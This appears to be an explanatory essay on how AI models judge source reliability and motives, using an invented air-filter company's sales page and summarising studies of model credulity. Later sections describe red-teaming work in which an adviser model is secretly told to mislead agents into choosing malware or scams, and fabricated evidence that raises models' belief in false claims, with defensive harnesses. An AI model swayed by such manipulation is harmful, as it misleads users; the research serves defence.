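A claim's improvement is how much closer it is to the truth than the model's first answer, or |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|. If the truth is 40 and the model's first answer is 100, a claim of 80 has an improvement of 60 − 40 = 20. A claim of 120 has an improvement of 60 − 80 = −20, so accepting it would make the answer worse.

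The table shows six of the models. The second column gives the probability that a model shifts its answer further for the more reliable of two sources when the question and the size of the error are the same. The last column gives how often a model kept a correct answer when given a false figure.

| Model | Source discernment | Moves further for the more reliable source | Truth discernment | Keeps a correct answer |
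|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | 51% | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 51% | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 52% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 51% | 0.16 | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 51% | 0.22 | 92% |

None of the 13 models scored above 0.06 for source discernment. They responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity (a correlation of 0.07) as to its reliability (0.03), though both effects were tiny. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness.

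Truth discernment was also low. When a model started with a wrong answer and changed it, it moved away from the truth slightly more often (22.1% of all trials) than towards it (21.3%). Larger and newer models were better at truth discernment and at keeping correct answers, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. The researchers suggest that a model can spot an implausible figure by reasoning, but needs specific knowledge about a source to judge it, which training may not provide.

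Models also used outside claims best on the question sets where they were already most accurate. An assistant that searches the web because it doesn't know the answer may therefore make worse use of what it finds.

The study may understate source discernment for two reasons. Its correlation pools questions whose answers differ greatly in size, so how far a model moves its answer depends heavily on the question. The models also didn't change their answer in 48% of trials, which leaves no movement to correlate with the source. The second column of the table avoids the first problem by comparing sources on the same question. Ties still pull its scores towards 50%, but not by enough to change the conclusion. If half of the comparisons were ties, a score of 52% would mean that the model favoured the more reliable source in only 54% of the others.

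A model might also reasonably discount a user's report of what a website said. The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini by stating that a web search had confirmed the attribution, or by presenting the claim as a search result, but neither made a clear difference.

The newest of the 13 models is GPT-5, from 2025, so the figures may not describe current assistants. In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, most agreed that a model should change its answer more in response to more reliable sources, and said they would trust it less if it didn't.

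### Knowing which sources are reliable and acting on it

A model could fail this test because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them correctly but ignores that judgement. To find out which, Ashkinaze and colleagues prompted models to rate the source's reliability from 0 to 1 before updating their answer.

The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the composite, so they were a moderately good guide to which sites were reliable. Under this prompt, how far a model moved had a correlation of only 0.09 with the composite but 0.46 with the model's own ratings. The ratings were therefore often wrong, and how far the models moved depended only loosely on them.

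The 0.46 correlation may overstate the source's influence. The prompt told the models to move further for sources they rated highly, and they wrote the rating just before the answer. A model might also have rated a source low because its claim looked wrong, just as the tourist lost trust in the stranger who mentioned a bear. The correlation would then partly reflect the claim rather than the source.

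The researchers tried four prompts in all:

- Rating the source first raised source discernment, though only from about 0.03 to 0.09.
- Treating the task as a Bayesian update also raised source discernment. But the models then moved too far in general and gave up more of their correct answers.
- Asking whether the original answer was correct helped models to keep correct answers.
- Reasoning step by step improved two of the measures related to truth.

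Rating the source first takes little effort and seems worth doing, but an assistant that relies on it alone will still treat reliable and unreliable news sites almost the same.

### Institutions, individuals and repeated claims

Early research on what persuades language models mostly left out the source. Wan and colleagues (2024), for example, studied the relevance and style of evidence but not who had written it. Schuster and colleagues studied that question in January 2026 and found that models distinguish between sources when the contrast is stark.

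Researchers gave 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality. Everyone and everything in the tables was fictional, so the models could not already know the answer. The researchers measured how likely a model was to pick each answer without any sources, then attributed the tables to different sources and measured the change.

All 13 models preferred attributed to unattributed information. Their combined preferences ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, which fits the preference for popular sites in the July study. Gender, age and academic titles had only weak effects.

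This isn't evidence that the models were right, because the conflicts had no correct answer. Schuster and colleagues also note that outside interests can capture institutions. Most of the models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when they had the option, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

The ranking was easy to reverse. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, every model switched to favouring it over the government agency's table, even though the repeat came from the same user and contained nothing new. The repeat shifted the models' preference by an average of 30 points on a probability scale, almost as much as a second user who independently agreed (34 points). When the two users appeared together above a single copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the agency's table. The models were evidently responding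 to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it.

A web search could easily recreate this situation, for example by returning the ten websites that copied Fernhill's press release and one careful article that questions it.

Telling a model to assess the sources and ignore "simple repetition" weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, so that when conflicting information included a repeated table, it responded as the original model had without the repeat. Combined with a prompt to consider the sources, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79% in a comparison between government and unattributed information, while keeping 73% of the original preference for the government. Someone who can't retrain the model can remove duplicate passages before it reads them,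 although this is harder with real web pages than with identical tables.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and the answers didn't always match the models' behaviour. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but significantly stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. An assistant's description of which sources it trusts is therefore weak evidence about which ones it will follow.

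### How far a track record reaches

In those two studies, models had to rely on a source's name or type. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (November 2026), Guan instead gave six models an explicit record of how often each of two sources had been right. Some of the models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, were newer than GPT-5.

In an invented village, Oren and Teo forecast the level of the river every week. In a 20-week log, one was right 18 times and the other 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were when one of the forecasters endorsed them. Some claims were new river forecasts. Others explained events in the village by a natural cause (goat pens had brought on a summer fever) or a spiritual one (spirits of the burial ground had brought it on).

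For new river forecasts, the better forecaster's endorsement was worth 16 to 41 points more than the other's. This suggests that models can use a track record when they are given one, which is more encouraging than the results for named news sites. For natural causes, five of the six models still gave the better forecaster an advantage of 18 to 30 points. For spiritual causes, the advantage was at most 6 points.

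Spiritual causes show a drop partly because most models initially gave the existence of spirits almost no probability. But when Guan asked the models to answer as villagers in a place where spirits exist, the gap remained in four of the five. The forecasters' explanations of how they knew also mattered. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, that forecaster's advantage on natural causes shrank by roughly 5 to 18 points, although the log was the same.

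Skill at predicting a river is weak evidence of knowledge about ghosts, so the models had reason not to extend their trust that far. It is less clear that they should have extended it to fevers. A forecaster who reads a marked post every week has no special knowledge of goats or disease, yet five models gave the forecaster substantial credit on those subjects because of the river predictions. A reader of the Fernhill page could make the same mistake by treating its accurate laboratory figure as evidence that it reports school absences accurately.

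Guan also found that models give more weight than people do to whether a speaker's expertise fits the subject. In a survey covering 24 countries, people found meaningless New-Age statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. Most of the models preferred the spiritual leader, and most switched to the physicist when the statements used words such as "entropy", even though these statements were equally meaningless. It is sensible to consider whether a speaker's expertise fits the subject, but an assistant must also notice when a statement is meaningless.

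### Media background checks

Before using an unfamiliar source, an assistant can look it up and write a short profile of it. Schlichtkrull calls this a media background check. It covers the source's owner, funding, purpose, known biases and failed fact-checks. The idea came partly from a test in which a popular chatbot read an article from Syrian state media and then denied that Syria's government had used chemical weapons.

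To write these checks automatically, Schlichtkrull ran a fixed set of Google searches about each source. A small question-answering model extracted answers from the results, and GPT-3.5 added them to the profile one at a time. The automatic profiles contained only 26% of the facts in Media Bias/Fact Check's profiles, or 23% without the search, and contradicted about 6%. In ten profiles that Schlichtkrull examined by hand, the most common omissions were names, such as the editor's. Current models would probably find much more.

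Even these incomplete profiles helped. Eleven researchers answered questions on disputed topics using two web pages that disagreed. They rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust at 2.9 without a background check and 2.0 with one, on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult).

In a second test, GPT-4 answered questions from a single page, with and without a background check on its source. Participants preferred the answer with the check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the other answer in 26. They also found the answers with a check less misleading. But the test measured impressions rather than accuracy, and all the participants were language technology researchers, several of whom worked on fact-checking.

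A background check relies on other sources that may also be unreliable, and checking those would lead to more sources. Schlichtkrull accepts that the process can only establish trust for a reader who already trusts something. In practice, the assistant can show where each fact in the profile came from and let the user decide whether to look further.

### What would count as a track record for Fernhill

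Ratings of news sites don't cover a maker of air filters, so the assistant has to build its own record. It first has to decide which claims belong in that record. A record covering all of Fernhill's claims would be too broad, because the company may report laboratory tests carefully and school results carelessly. The table sorts the invented page's claims by kind.

| Kind of claim | Record so far | What would extend it |
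|---|---|---|
| Summaries of published research | One checked, accurate | Other studies that Fernhill has cited |
| Laboratory measurements | One checked, accurate | Figures for older filters, compared with independent tests |
| Results at customers' schools | None checked | Earlier figures for absences, compared with attendance records |

Olsson's approach gives a rough estimate of a source's reliability from such a record. If a reader starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then checks n claims and finds k of them right, the source's expected reliability is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Oren or Teo's 18 out of 20 gives 86%. Fernhill's two accurate claims would give only 75%, even if they were the right kind of claim.

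The two claims that checked out are also not a fair sample, because Fernhill chose which statements to support with a link, and a careful company would link only to sources that agree with it. They suggest that Fernhill's sourced claims are usually accurate, but they are much weaker evidence about the claim it left without a source.

An assistant checking Fernhill's background could look for rulings by advertising regulators, court cases, product recalls and tests by consumer groups. It should also look for corrections, since a company that has publicly withdrawn a wrong figure has shown that it checks its claims. If the assistant finds nothing, it should treat Fernhill's record as unknown rather than clean.

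The size of a source's past errors can be more useful than their number. Suppose Fernhill had published five earlier figures for falls in absences, and attendance records showed that the real falls were typically half as large. The assistant could then expect a fall nearer 15% than the claimed 30%, instead of rejecting the claim outright.

No one has checked any of Fernhill's claims about its customers' schools. In the Admiralty code, the 30% figure gets an F for the source and a 6 for the statement. The laboratory result gets a much better number because the laboratory's own report supports it, though Fernhill's letter grade is still F.

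## Weighing what the source stands to gain

Fernhill makes money if a school believes its invented page, so it has a motive. A source's motive covers both what it gains if readers believe it (its incentive) and how much it cares about their good (its intention). A defender of Fernhill might object that judging a claim by its author's motives is a fallacy, because whether absences fell by 30% doesn't depend on who reports it.

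### When motive is relevant

Logicians call the fallacy ad hominem, Latin for "against the person". Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, describes its basic form as concluding that a claim is unacceptable because the person making it is objectionable. This fails because a speaker's character doesn't change the facts, and a terrible person can have excellent reasons. Aikin counts pointing to a conflict of interest as one variety of the argument.

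But people often have only someone's word to rely on, so it matters who that person is. Aikin points out that trust in an expert rests on the expert's competence, sincerity and fairness. If these qualities are good reasons to believe someone, doubts about them are good reasons to believe that person less. A financial interest raises doubts about sincerity and fairness.

In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) considers it often reasonable for lawyers to attack a witness's credibility in court. Walton suggests asking whether the critic wants to reject the claim outright or only give the speaker's support for it less weight. In one of Walton's examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to. The child can fairly question the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to call the argument worthless, because the parent might have good medical evidence. This example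 is about hypocrisy, but the same distinction applies to money. An assistant can give Fernhill's word less weight because of its profits, but can't conclude from them that absences didn't fall.

*Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem* notes that a personal attack can also be weak without being a fallacy. The argument "Fernhill sells filters, so doubt its laboratory figure" is weak in this way because anyone can read the laboratory's report.

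### Evidence the reader has checked

Suppose a baker tells a customer that a loaf is fresh. The baker wants to sell it, so the statement alone isn't worth much. If the customer squeezes the loaf and finds it soft, the baker's wish to sell stops mattering, because it has no effect on how the loaf feels. In probability theory, the evidence "screens off" the motive:

P(claim | evidence, motive) = P(claim | evidence)

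The vertical bar means "given". Once the customer has the evidence, learning about the motive leaves the probability unchanged.

The equation can fail in two ways. The customer may not be able to judge the evidence, for example if the bakery uses an additive that keeps old bread soft. Or the baker may have chosen which loaf to hand over.

A school that has read the laboratory's report doesn't need to trust Fernhill about that test. But Fernhill chose which test to publish. If it had sent the filter to five laboratories and linked only to the best result, the report would still be accurate, but the filter would usually perform worse than it did in that test. So once an assistant has checked a piece of evidence, the source's motive matters only as a reason to look for evidence the source left out. The absence figure is supported only by Fernhill's word, so motive bears directly on whether to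 believe it.

### Facts chosen by an interested party

*Filtered evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. A company produces such evidence when it publishes the facts that help its case and withholds those that hurt it.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) shows how much the selection of facts can matter. In its example, a coin lands on one side two times in three, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them.

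- If the speaker had planned to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads.
- If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

The same true statement can support opposite conclusions, so a reader has to consider how the source chose what to report. Suppose Fernhill's page quoted three schools where absences had fallen. That would be encouraging if Fernhill had only three customers, but discouraging if it had ten and would have quoted every school with good news.

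In *The Bottom Line*, the owners of two boxes bid for the services of a "clever arguer", who then argues that the winner's box contains a diamond. The arguer's conclusion shows only which owner paid more. The facts in the argument can still be informative, because it is often hard to make a good case for a false claim.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, "g", suggests comparing the case with what you would expect from a skilled arguer. If the case for a box is about as good as a skilled arguer could make when the evidence is evenly balanced, the probability should stay at 50%. A better case should raise it, and a worse one should lower it. By this standard, a large company that supports its main selling point with a single unsourced number has done worse than expected, since attendance records are easy to collect. The same number from a new company with two customers would be less surprising.

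The inference works only if the arguer has finished making their case. In another of the commenter's examples, lightning strikes the arguer just after the opening sentence, so we can't infer anything from the lack of further evidence. An assistant that has seen only a search extract is in a similar position and should open the full page before it concludes that something is missing.

Yudkowsky also warns against using a source's selection of evidence as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. People who know the best arguments for their own side can't assume that an opponent's one-sided case leaves out even more of them, so they have to deal with the facts it contains. A one-sided case is most dangerous for someone who is new to a subject and has heard only that side, such as a head teacher who has never compared air filters.

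### When silence is informative

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined how much a buyer can learn from what a seller doesn't mention. They assumed that sellers can withhold facts but can't lie about them, because buyers can verify whatever sellers publish.

Suppose every filter maker has tested its product in a classroom. The results range evenly from 0% to 100% of particles removed, and buyers know this. If no maker published, buyers would expect 50% from every filter, so makers with results above 50% would publish them. Buyers would then expect only 25% from the silent makers, so those above 25% would publish too. This continues until every maker except the worst has a reason to publish, so a buyer who assumes the worst about a silent maker is right.

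This requires the buyer to know what the seller wants and what facts the seller has, and to be sceptical when the seller leaves something out. A school reading Fernhill's page doesn't know whether Fernhill ever tested its filter in a classroom.

Now suppose only half of the makers have run a classroom test. Those with results above about 41% publish them, and the rest stay silent. About 71% of the silent makers never ran a test, and their filters remove 50% on average. The other 29% are hiding results that average 21%. The average for all silent makers is therefore 41%, so those with lower results can't gain by publishing. Silence should lower a buyer's estimate from 50% to 41%, but a buyer who accused a silent maker of hiding a bad test would be wrong about 71% of the time.

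Competition between sellers can help, because a rival has reason to publish a test in which Fernhill's filter did badly. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't always protect naive or poorly informed buyers, but that it can when the sellers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Filter makers compete for customers, but they all want schools to believe that filters improve attendance, so none has much reason to publish evidence against that claim. An assistant should look for that evidence from a health agency or a researcher with nothing to sell.

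### What sponsorship does to research

Medicine has some of the best evidence on how money affects published results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with those funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The usual signs of a badly run trial did not explain the difference.

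How much to discount a sponsored study depends on whether the extra 27% of favourable results concern treatments that work or treatments that don't. Suppose half of all treatments work, and independent studies favour 60% of those that work and 30% of those that don't. A favourable independent study then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If sponsorship raised both figures by 27%, to 76% and 38%, the ratio would still be 2. If all the extra favourable results concerned treatments that don't work, the 60% would stay the same, the 30% would rise to 54%, and the ratio would fall to 1.1.

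Selective publication would have an effect between these extremes. If sponsors left 40% of their unfavourable studies unpublished, 71% of published studies would be favourable for treatments that work, and 42% for treatments that don't. Favourable results would be about 28% more common overall, close to what the review found, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.7. In this made-up case, a reader who ignored every sponsored study would lose far more information than the bias had destroyed.

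### Combining incentive and intention

A paid recommendation from a close friend may deserve more trust than one from a stranger with the same fee. Oktar and colleagues built a model of this in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*. Vigilance means adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's competence and motives, and their model covers the motives. The speaker considers a joint reward:

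joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (entirely selfish) to 1 (cares only about the listener). The higher the joint reward, the more likely the speaker is to recommend the product. The listener then works backwards from the recommendation to estimate how good the product is.

In a simplified version, a friend either recommends a gym or says nothing, and saying nothing is worth 0. The listener gets a reward of 1 from a good gym and 0 from a bad one. A referral bonus is worth 1 to the friend. The probability of a recommendation is

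1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4 × joint reward))

The 4 sets how consistently the friend acts on the reward. Suppose the friend is fairly selfish, with λ = 0.2. Without a bonus, the joint reward is 0.2 for a good gym and 0 for a bad one, so the friend recommends a good gym 69% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the recommendation is 69 ÷ 50, or 1.38. With a bonus, those rates rise to 98% and 96%, and the ratio falls to 1.02.

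The table also gives the ratios for a kinder friend and for other kinds of payment.

| What the friend gets for recommending the gym | Selfish friend (λ = 0.2) | Kind friend (λ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus only if the gym is bad | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| A bonus either way | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Nothing | 1.38 | 1.92 |
| A bonus only if the gym is good | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| A loss of 1 either way | 2.12 | 2.96 |

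If the selfish friend gets an ordinary bonus, the recommendation is almost worthless as evidence for the gym, but it isn't evidence against it. The ratio falls below 1 only when the friend profits from the listener's loss, for example by passing on a bad gym contract. Likewise, a seller's ordinary profit motive is a reason to discount a claim, but not to treat it as probably false.

Kindness can offset the effect of a bonus, so the kind friend with a bonus (1.42) is about as informative as the selfish friend without one (1.38). If the friend earns a bonus only when the gym is good, kindness makes no difference, because even a selfish friend wants the same outcome as the listener.

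The last row shows why people trust statements against interest, which are statements that harm the speaker. American courts, for example, can admit some of these as evidence even when the person who made them can't testify. They are rare, since the selfish friend in the last row would recommend even a good gym only 8% of the time. An example would be a seller's admission on a sales page that the filter works poorly with the windows open. But a seller can also confess to a trivial fault to appear honest, so the confession, though good evidence of the fault, is weak evidence for everything else on the page.

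If the selfish friend doesn't recommend the gym, that is stronger evidence against it when the friend could have earned a bonus for recommending it. The likelihood ratio is 0.46 when a bonus is available, compared with 0.62 when there is none.

### How people judge paid advice

Oktar and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In the first experiment, 626 American adults read about recommendations for credit cards, houses or medicines. In the credit card version, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended a card and earned a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For all 16 combinations, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was.

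People trusted kinder advisers more and better-paid advisers less, and a bonus reduced trust less when the adviser was kind. The model's predictions, based on participants' own ratings of the advisers and bonuses, correlated with the average answers at 0.94 to 0.99. But simply subtracting the incentive from the benevolence explained just as much of the variation in individual answers (about 32%).

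In the second experiment, the adviser and the listener gained together, so the simple rule and the model made different predictions. For example, the two people split the credit card bonus equally. The simple rule still predicts less trust when the bonus is bigger, while the model predicts more. The 555 participants trusted advisers more when the bonus was bigger. In each of the three scenarios, the model's correlation with the average answers was 0.96, while the simple rule's correlations were negative (−0.21 to −0.59).

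However, the researchers told participants that the rewards were linked, and excluded 83 people who didn't understand this. The experiment therefore shows that people can take shared interests into account, but not that they would notice them unaided. An assistant may help a user by saying plainly how an adviser earns money.

### Language models and sponsored videos

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave language models the scenarios from the first of these experiments. They also tested three of the models on real advertising. They removed the brand names from the transcripts of 300 randomly selected YouTube videos with sponsored segments, then asked the models to rate the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. Finally, they calculated the quality rating that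 the vigilance model predicts from each language model's own ratings of trust and gain.

The table shows the correlations between the predicted ratings and the ones the models gave. The ranges cover four versions of the instructions.

| Model | Short scenarios | Sponsored videos | Sponsored videos, with a reminder about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
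| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The models took motives into account in the short scenarios but hardly at all with the videos. When reminded to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives", they did clearly better in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and instructions, but the correlations remained far below those for the scenarios. The fit was usually worse for longer transcripts, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracts the models.

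The gap may exaggerate the problem. In the scenarios, payments ranged from nothing to $1,000, and the recommendations differed in little else. Every video had a sponsor, so the incentives probably varied less, which tends to lower a correlation. A transcript also describes the product, and a model that rated the product on its described features would score lower on the test without making a mistake. The test measures whether a model's ratings are consistent with one another, not whether they are right about any product.

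Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. In the short scenarios, three models built for reasoning, o3-mini (0.72), o1 (0.71) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.33), scored lower than the best ordinary models.

### Harmful advice to AI agents

Those models are now old, but much newer ones are also too trusting. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models worked as agents on 24 tasks of three kinds: finding a safe video game download among websites with malware, choosing the best of four online listings without falling for a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. They received advice from another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer and hidden instructions either to help or to mislead them.

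Without advice, the agents succeeded in about 71% of tasks on average. Misleading advice lowered this by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. An agent's success without advice didn't significantly predict its success with misleading advice. The drop from misleading advice also varied between tasks for the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points when choosing code and 75 when looking for the download, though there were only four download tasks.

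When asked, the models could often tell that the advice was bad. The researchers had them rate the value of the suggested action from −1 to 1, and the average was −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fail because they trust the adviser without evaluating the advice. The ratings are averages, though, so the models may still have misjudged many individual suggestions.

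The researchers' remedy is a "vigilance harness", a program that separates the agent's judgement from the adviser's persuasion. It makes three separate requests to the model. One identifies the action that the adviser recommends. Another rates the value of that action, v, without showing the adviser's message. The last asks what the agent would do without any advice. The program then updates its trust in the adviser, t, in three steps:

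1. Convert the rating into a measure of how well it fits a helpful adviser: g = (1 + v) ÷ 2.
2. Combine this with the earlier trust using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability: p = g × t ÷ (g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − t)).
3. Move part of the way towards the result: new trust = t + 0.5 × |v| × (p − t).

If the adviser and the agent prefer different actions, the program follows the adviser only when its trust in the adviser is higher than its estimate of the agent's own ability.

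The researchers also tried a simple warning that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The table gives the average success rates implied by their results.

| Protection | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness protects agents well, but apparently by making them ignore most advice. Both success rates with the harness are close to the 71% that agents achieved alone. The agents kept only about 3 of the 20 points that good advice had added, although the researchers write that the harness largely retains the benefits of good advice.

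The formulas help explain this. Suppose trust starts at 0.5 and the agent's ability is 0.7. A rating of 0.54, the average for helpful advice, raises trust to only 0.57, so the agent still follows its own judgement. In a task with a single decision, the adviser could change the agent's mind only if the rating exceeded 0.89.

An assistant can still borrow the idea of judging an action separately from the pitch for it. It could list what the school needs from a filter before reading Fernhill's page, then compare products against that list.

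### Warnings about intent

A second model that has examined the evidence can also provide a warning. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Facade of Truth* with MisBelief, a benchmark of 4,800 false claims on subjects such as health and sport, each paired with fabricated evidence that is hard to disprove. Seven models, the newest of which was GPT-5, rated their belief in the claims from 1 to 5.

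The evidence raised the belief ratings by 93% on average. For the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.9 to 3.9. The evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's answers to requests for advice, often replacing cautious suggestions with riskier ones. Qwen-turbo rated the subtlest claims higher when it reasoned before answering (4.1) than when it didn't (3.4). Wan and colleagues suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to whether the evidence is coherent and too little to whether it is true.

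To counter this, the researchers had a second model describe the intent behind the evidence, such as selective citation or misleading framing, and placed that description before the evidence. This lowered belief by 8% to 41%, depending on the models. Warnings from GPT-4.1 worked best, but GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, which may have made the deception easier for it to recognise. When GPT-5 wrote its own warnings, its rating for the subtlest claims fell from 3.9 to 3.4, still far above the original 1.9.

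These tests used only false claims, so a warning that made models doubt everything would have looked just as successful. Wan and colleagues also argue that models can detect intent, because GPT-5 classified about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim. But honest evidence supports its claim too, so this doesn't show that a model can recognise deception.

An assistant that put the same warning on every sales page would risk being too sceptical. It would help the school more by explaining what Fernhill gains from a particular claim and what evidence is missing.

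### What Fernhill gains

Fernhill will probably sell more filters if schools believe the absence figure, whether or not it is true, and nothing on its page commits it to pay if the figure is wrong. It is in much the same position as the friend who earns a bonus either way. Its word alone is therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1 unless Fernhill cares a great deal about its customers, which the assistant cannot measure.

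None of this implies that Fernhill is lying. Its staff may believe the figure because they remember the schools that wrote to thank them and never heard from the others.

The first two statements have already checked out, so the assistant doesn't need to discount them because of who published them. It should use Fernhill's motive to decide what to search for next, such as studies that found no link between pollution and test scores, or other laboratory tests of the same filter.

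A school can also try to change Fernhill's incentives by asking it to promise a refund if the school's absences don't fall further than those at similar schools without the filter. If Fernhill agreed to a refund large enough to cause it a serious loss, its claim would deserve more weight. A refusal would be weaker evidence against the claim, because absences depend on flu outbreaks and many other things that a filter maker can't control.

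## Combining the findings into a confidence for each claim

The checks have already settled some of the claims on the invented Fernhill page, such as the laboratory result. The claim that matters most to a school is that the filter reduces absences. The assistant has to estimate the probability that this is true from only Fernhill's word, its thin record and its obvious motive for making the claim.

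### The absence claim in odds

Assigning a probability requires an exact claim. Here, the claim is that the filter cuts absences substantially, meaning by at least a tenth compared with similar schools that don't have it. The page and all the inputs are invented.

Suppose the assistant gives the claim a prior of 20% before it reads the page. It then estimates that Fernhill would be 90% likely to publish an impressive absence figure if the claim were true, and 60% likely if it were false. The second estimate is high because absences rise and fall for many reasons, so some schools will have had a good year, and Fernhill earns money from the figure either way.

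- Prior odds: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25
- Likelihood ratio: 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5
- Posterior odds: 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375
- Posterior probability: 0.375 ÷ 1.375 = 27%

Now suppose the claim comes from a disinterested evaluator, such as a public health agency that ran its own trial. The agency would have an 80% chance of reporting a substantial effect if there were one and a 10% chance if there weren't. The likelihood ratio is 8, the posterior odds are 2 to 1, and the probability is 67%. The agency is less likely than Fernhill to announce a real effect, because a trial can miss one, but its report is better evidence because it would seldom announce an effect that doesn't exist.

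With the same inputs, Fernhill's silence would have lowered the probability from 20% to 6%. A company that publishes 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false stays silent 10% and 40% of the time, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.25. Fernhill would publish in 66% of cases overall. The average of the probabilities after publication (27%) and after silence (6%), weighted by how often each occurs, is the original 20%, so a reader who would become more confident whether or not Fernhill published has made a mistake.

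The three inputs are not equally important. In the table, each one varies while the other two stay the same.

| Input | Range | Probability after Fernhill's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% to 40% | 7% to 50% |
| Chance of publishing if the claim is true | 70% to 100% | 23% to 29% |
| Chance of publishing if the claim is false | 80% down to 30% | 22% to 43% |

The assistant can guess the second input with little loss. It should spend its time on the prior, for example by looking for trials of any classroom filter, and on checking whether Fernhill has published wrong figures before.

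### What checked facts reveal about unchecked ones

Fernhill's first two statements passed their checks, but how much that should raise confidence in the third depends on who chose the facts.

An assistant might start with even odds that the author is careful. A careful author would get each of two easily checked facts right with probability 0.98, and a careless one with probability 0.90, because even a careless author can copy a figure that any reader could look up. If the facts are otherwise independent, confirming both has a likelihood ratio of 0.98² ÷ 0.90², or about 1.19, which raises the probability that the author is careful from 50% to only 54%.

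If the reader had drawn the two facts at random from all the author's claims, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.50, since a careless author's other claims are often wrong. Confirming both would then give a likelihood ratio of 3.61 and raise the probability to 78%.

Even that helps the absence claim only slightly. Suppose a careful company would publish the claim 30% of the time if it were false, and a careless one 90% of the time. Both would publish it 90% of the time if it were true. If the company is equally likely to be careful or careless, the chance that it would publish the claim if it were false is 60%, the figure used in the first calculation.

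| What the reader has checked | Chance that Fernhill is careful | Chance that the filter cuts absences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 27% |
| Two easy facts | 54% | 28% |
| Two facts drawn at random | 78% | 34% |
| Enough to be certain that Fernhill is careful | 100% | 43% |

The last row shows the highest confidence that Fernhill's good character can support with these inputs, since a careful company can still be wrong about what made absences fall.

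A failed check is stronger evidence than a successful one. If one easy fact turned out to be false, the chance that the author is careful would fall from 50% to 17%. It would fall to 9% if the false fact had been drawn at random.

A reader should therefore choose which claims to check, and not just follow the author's links. The reader can number the checkable claims and draw a few at random, or pick those that a careless author would probably get wrong. On Fernhill's page, the draw might include the absence figure, which the assistant can't verify. That counts slightly against Fernhill, because a careful author would be more likely to have given a source, but it isn't a failed check. If the school can get attendance records, they would be much better evidence about absences than any test of Fernhill's reliability.

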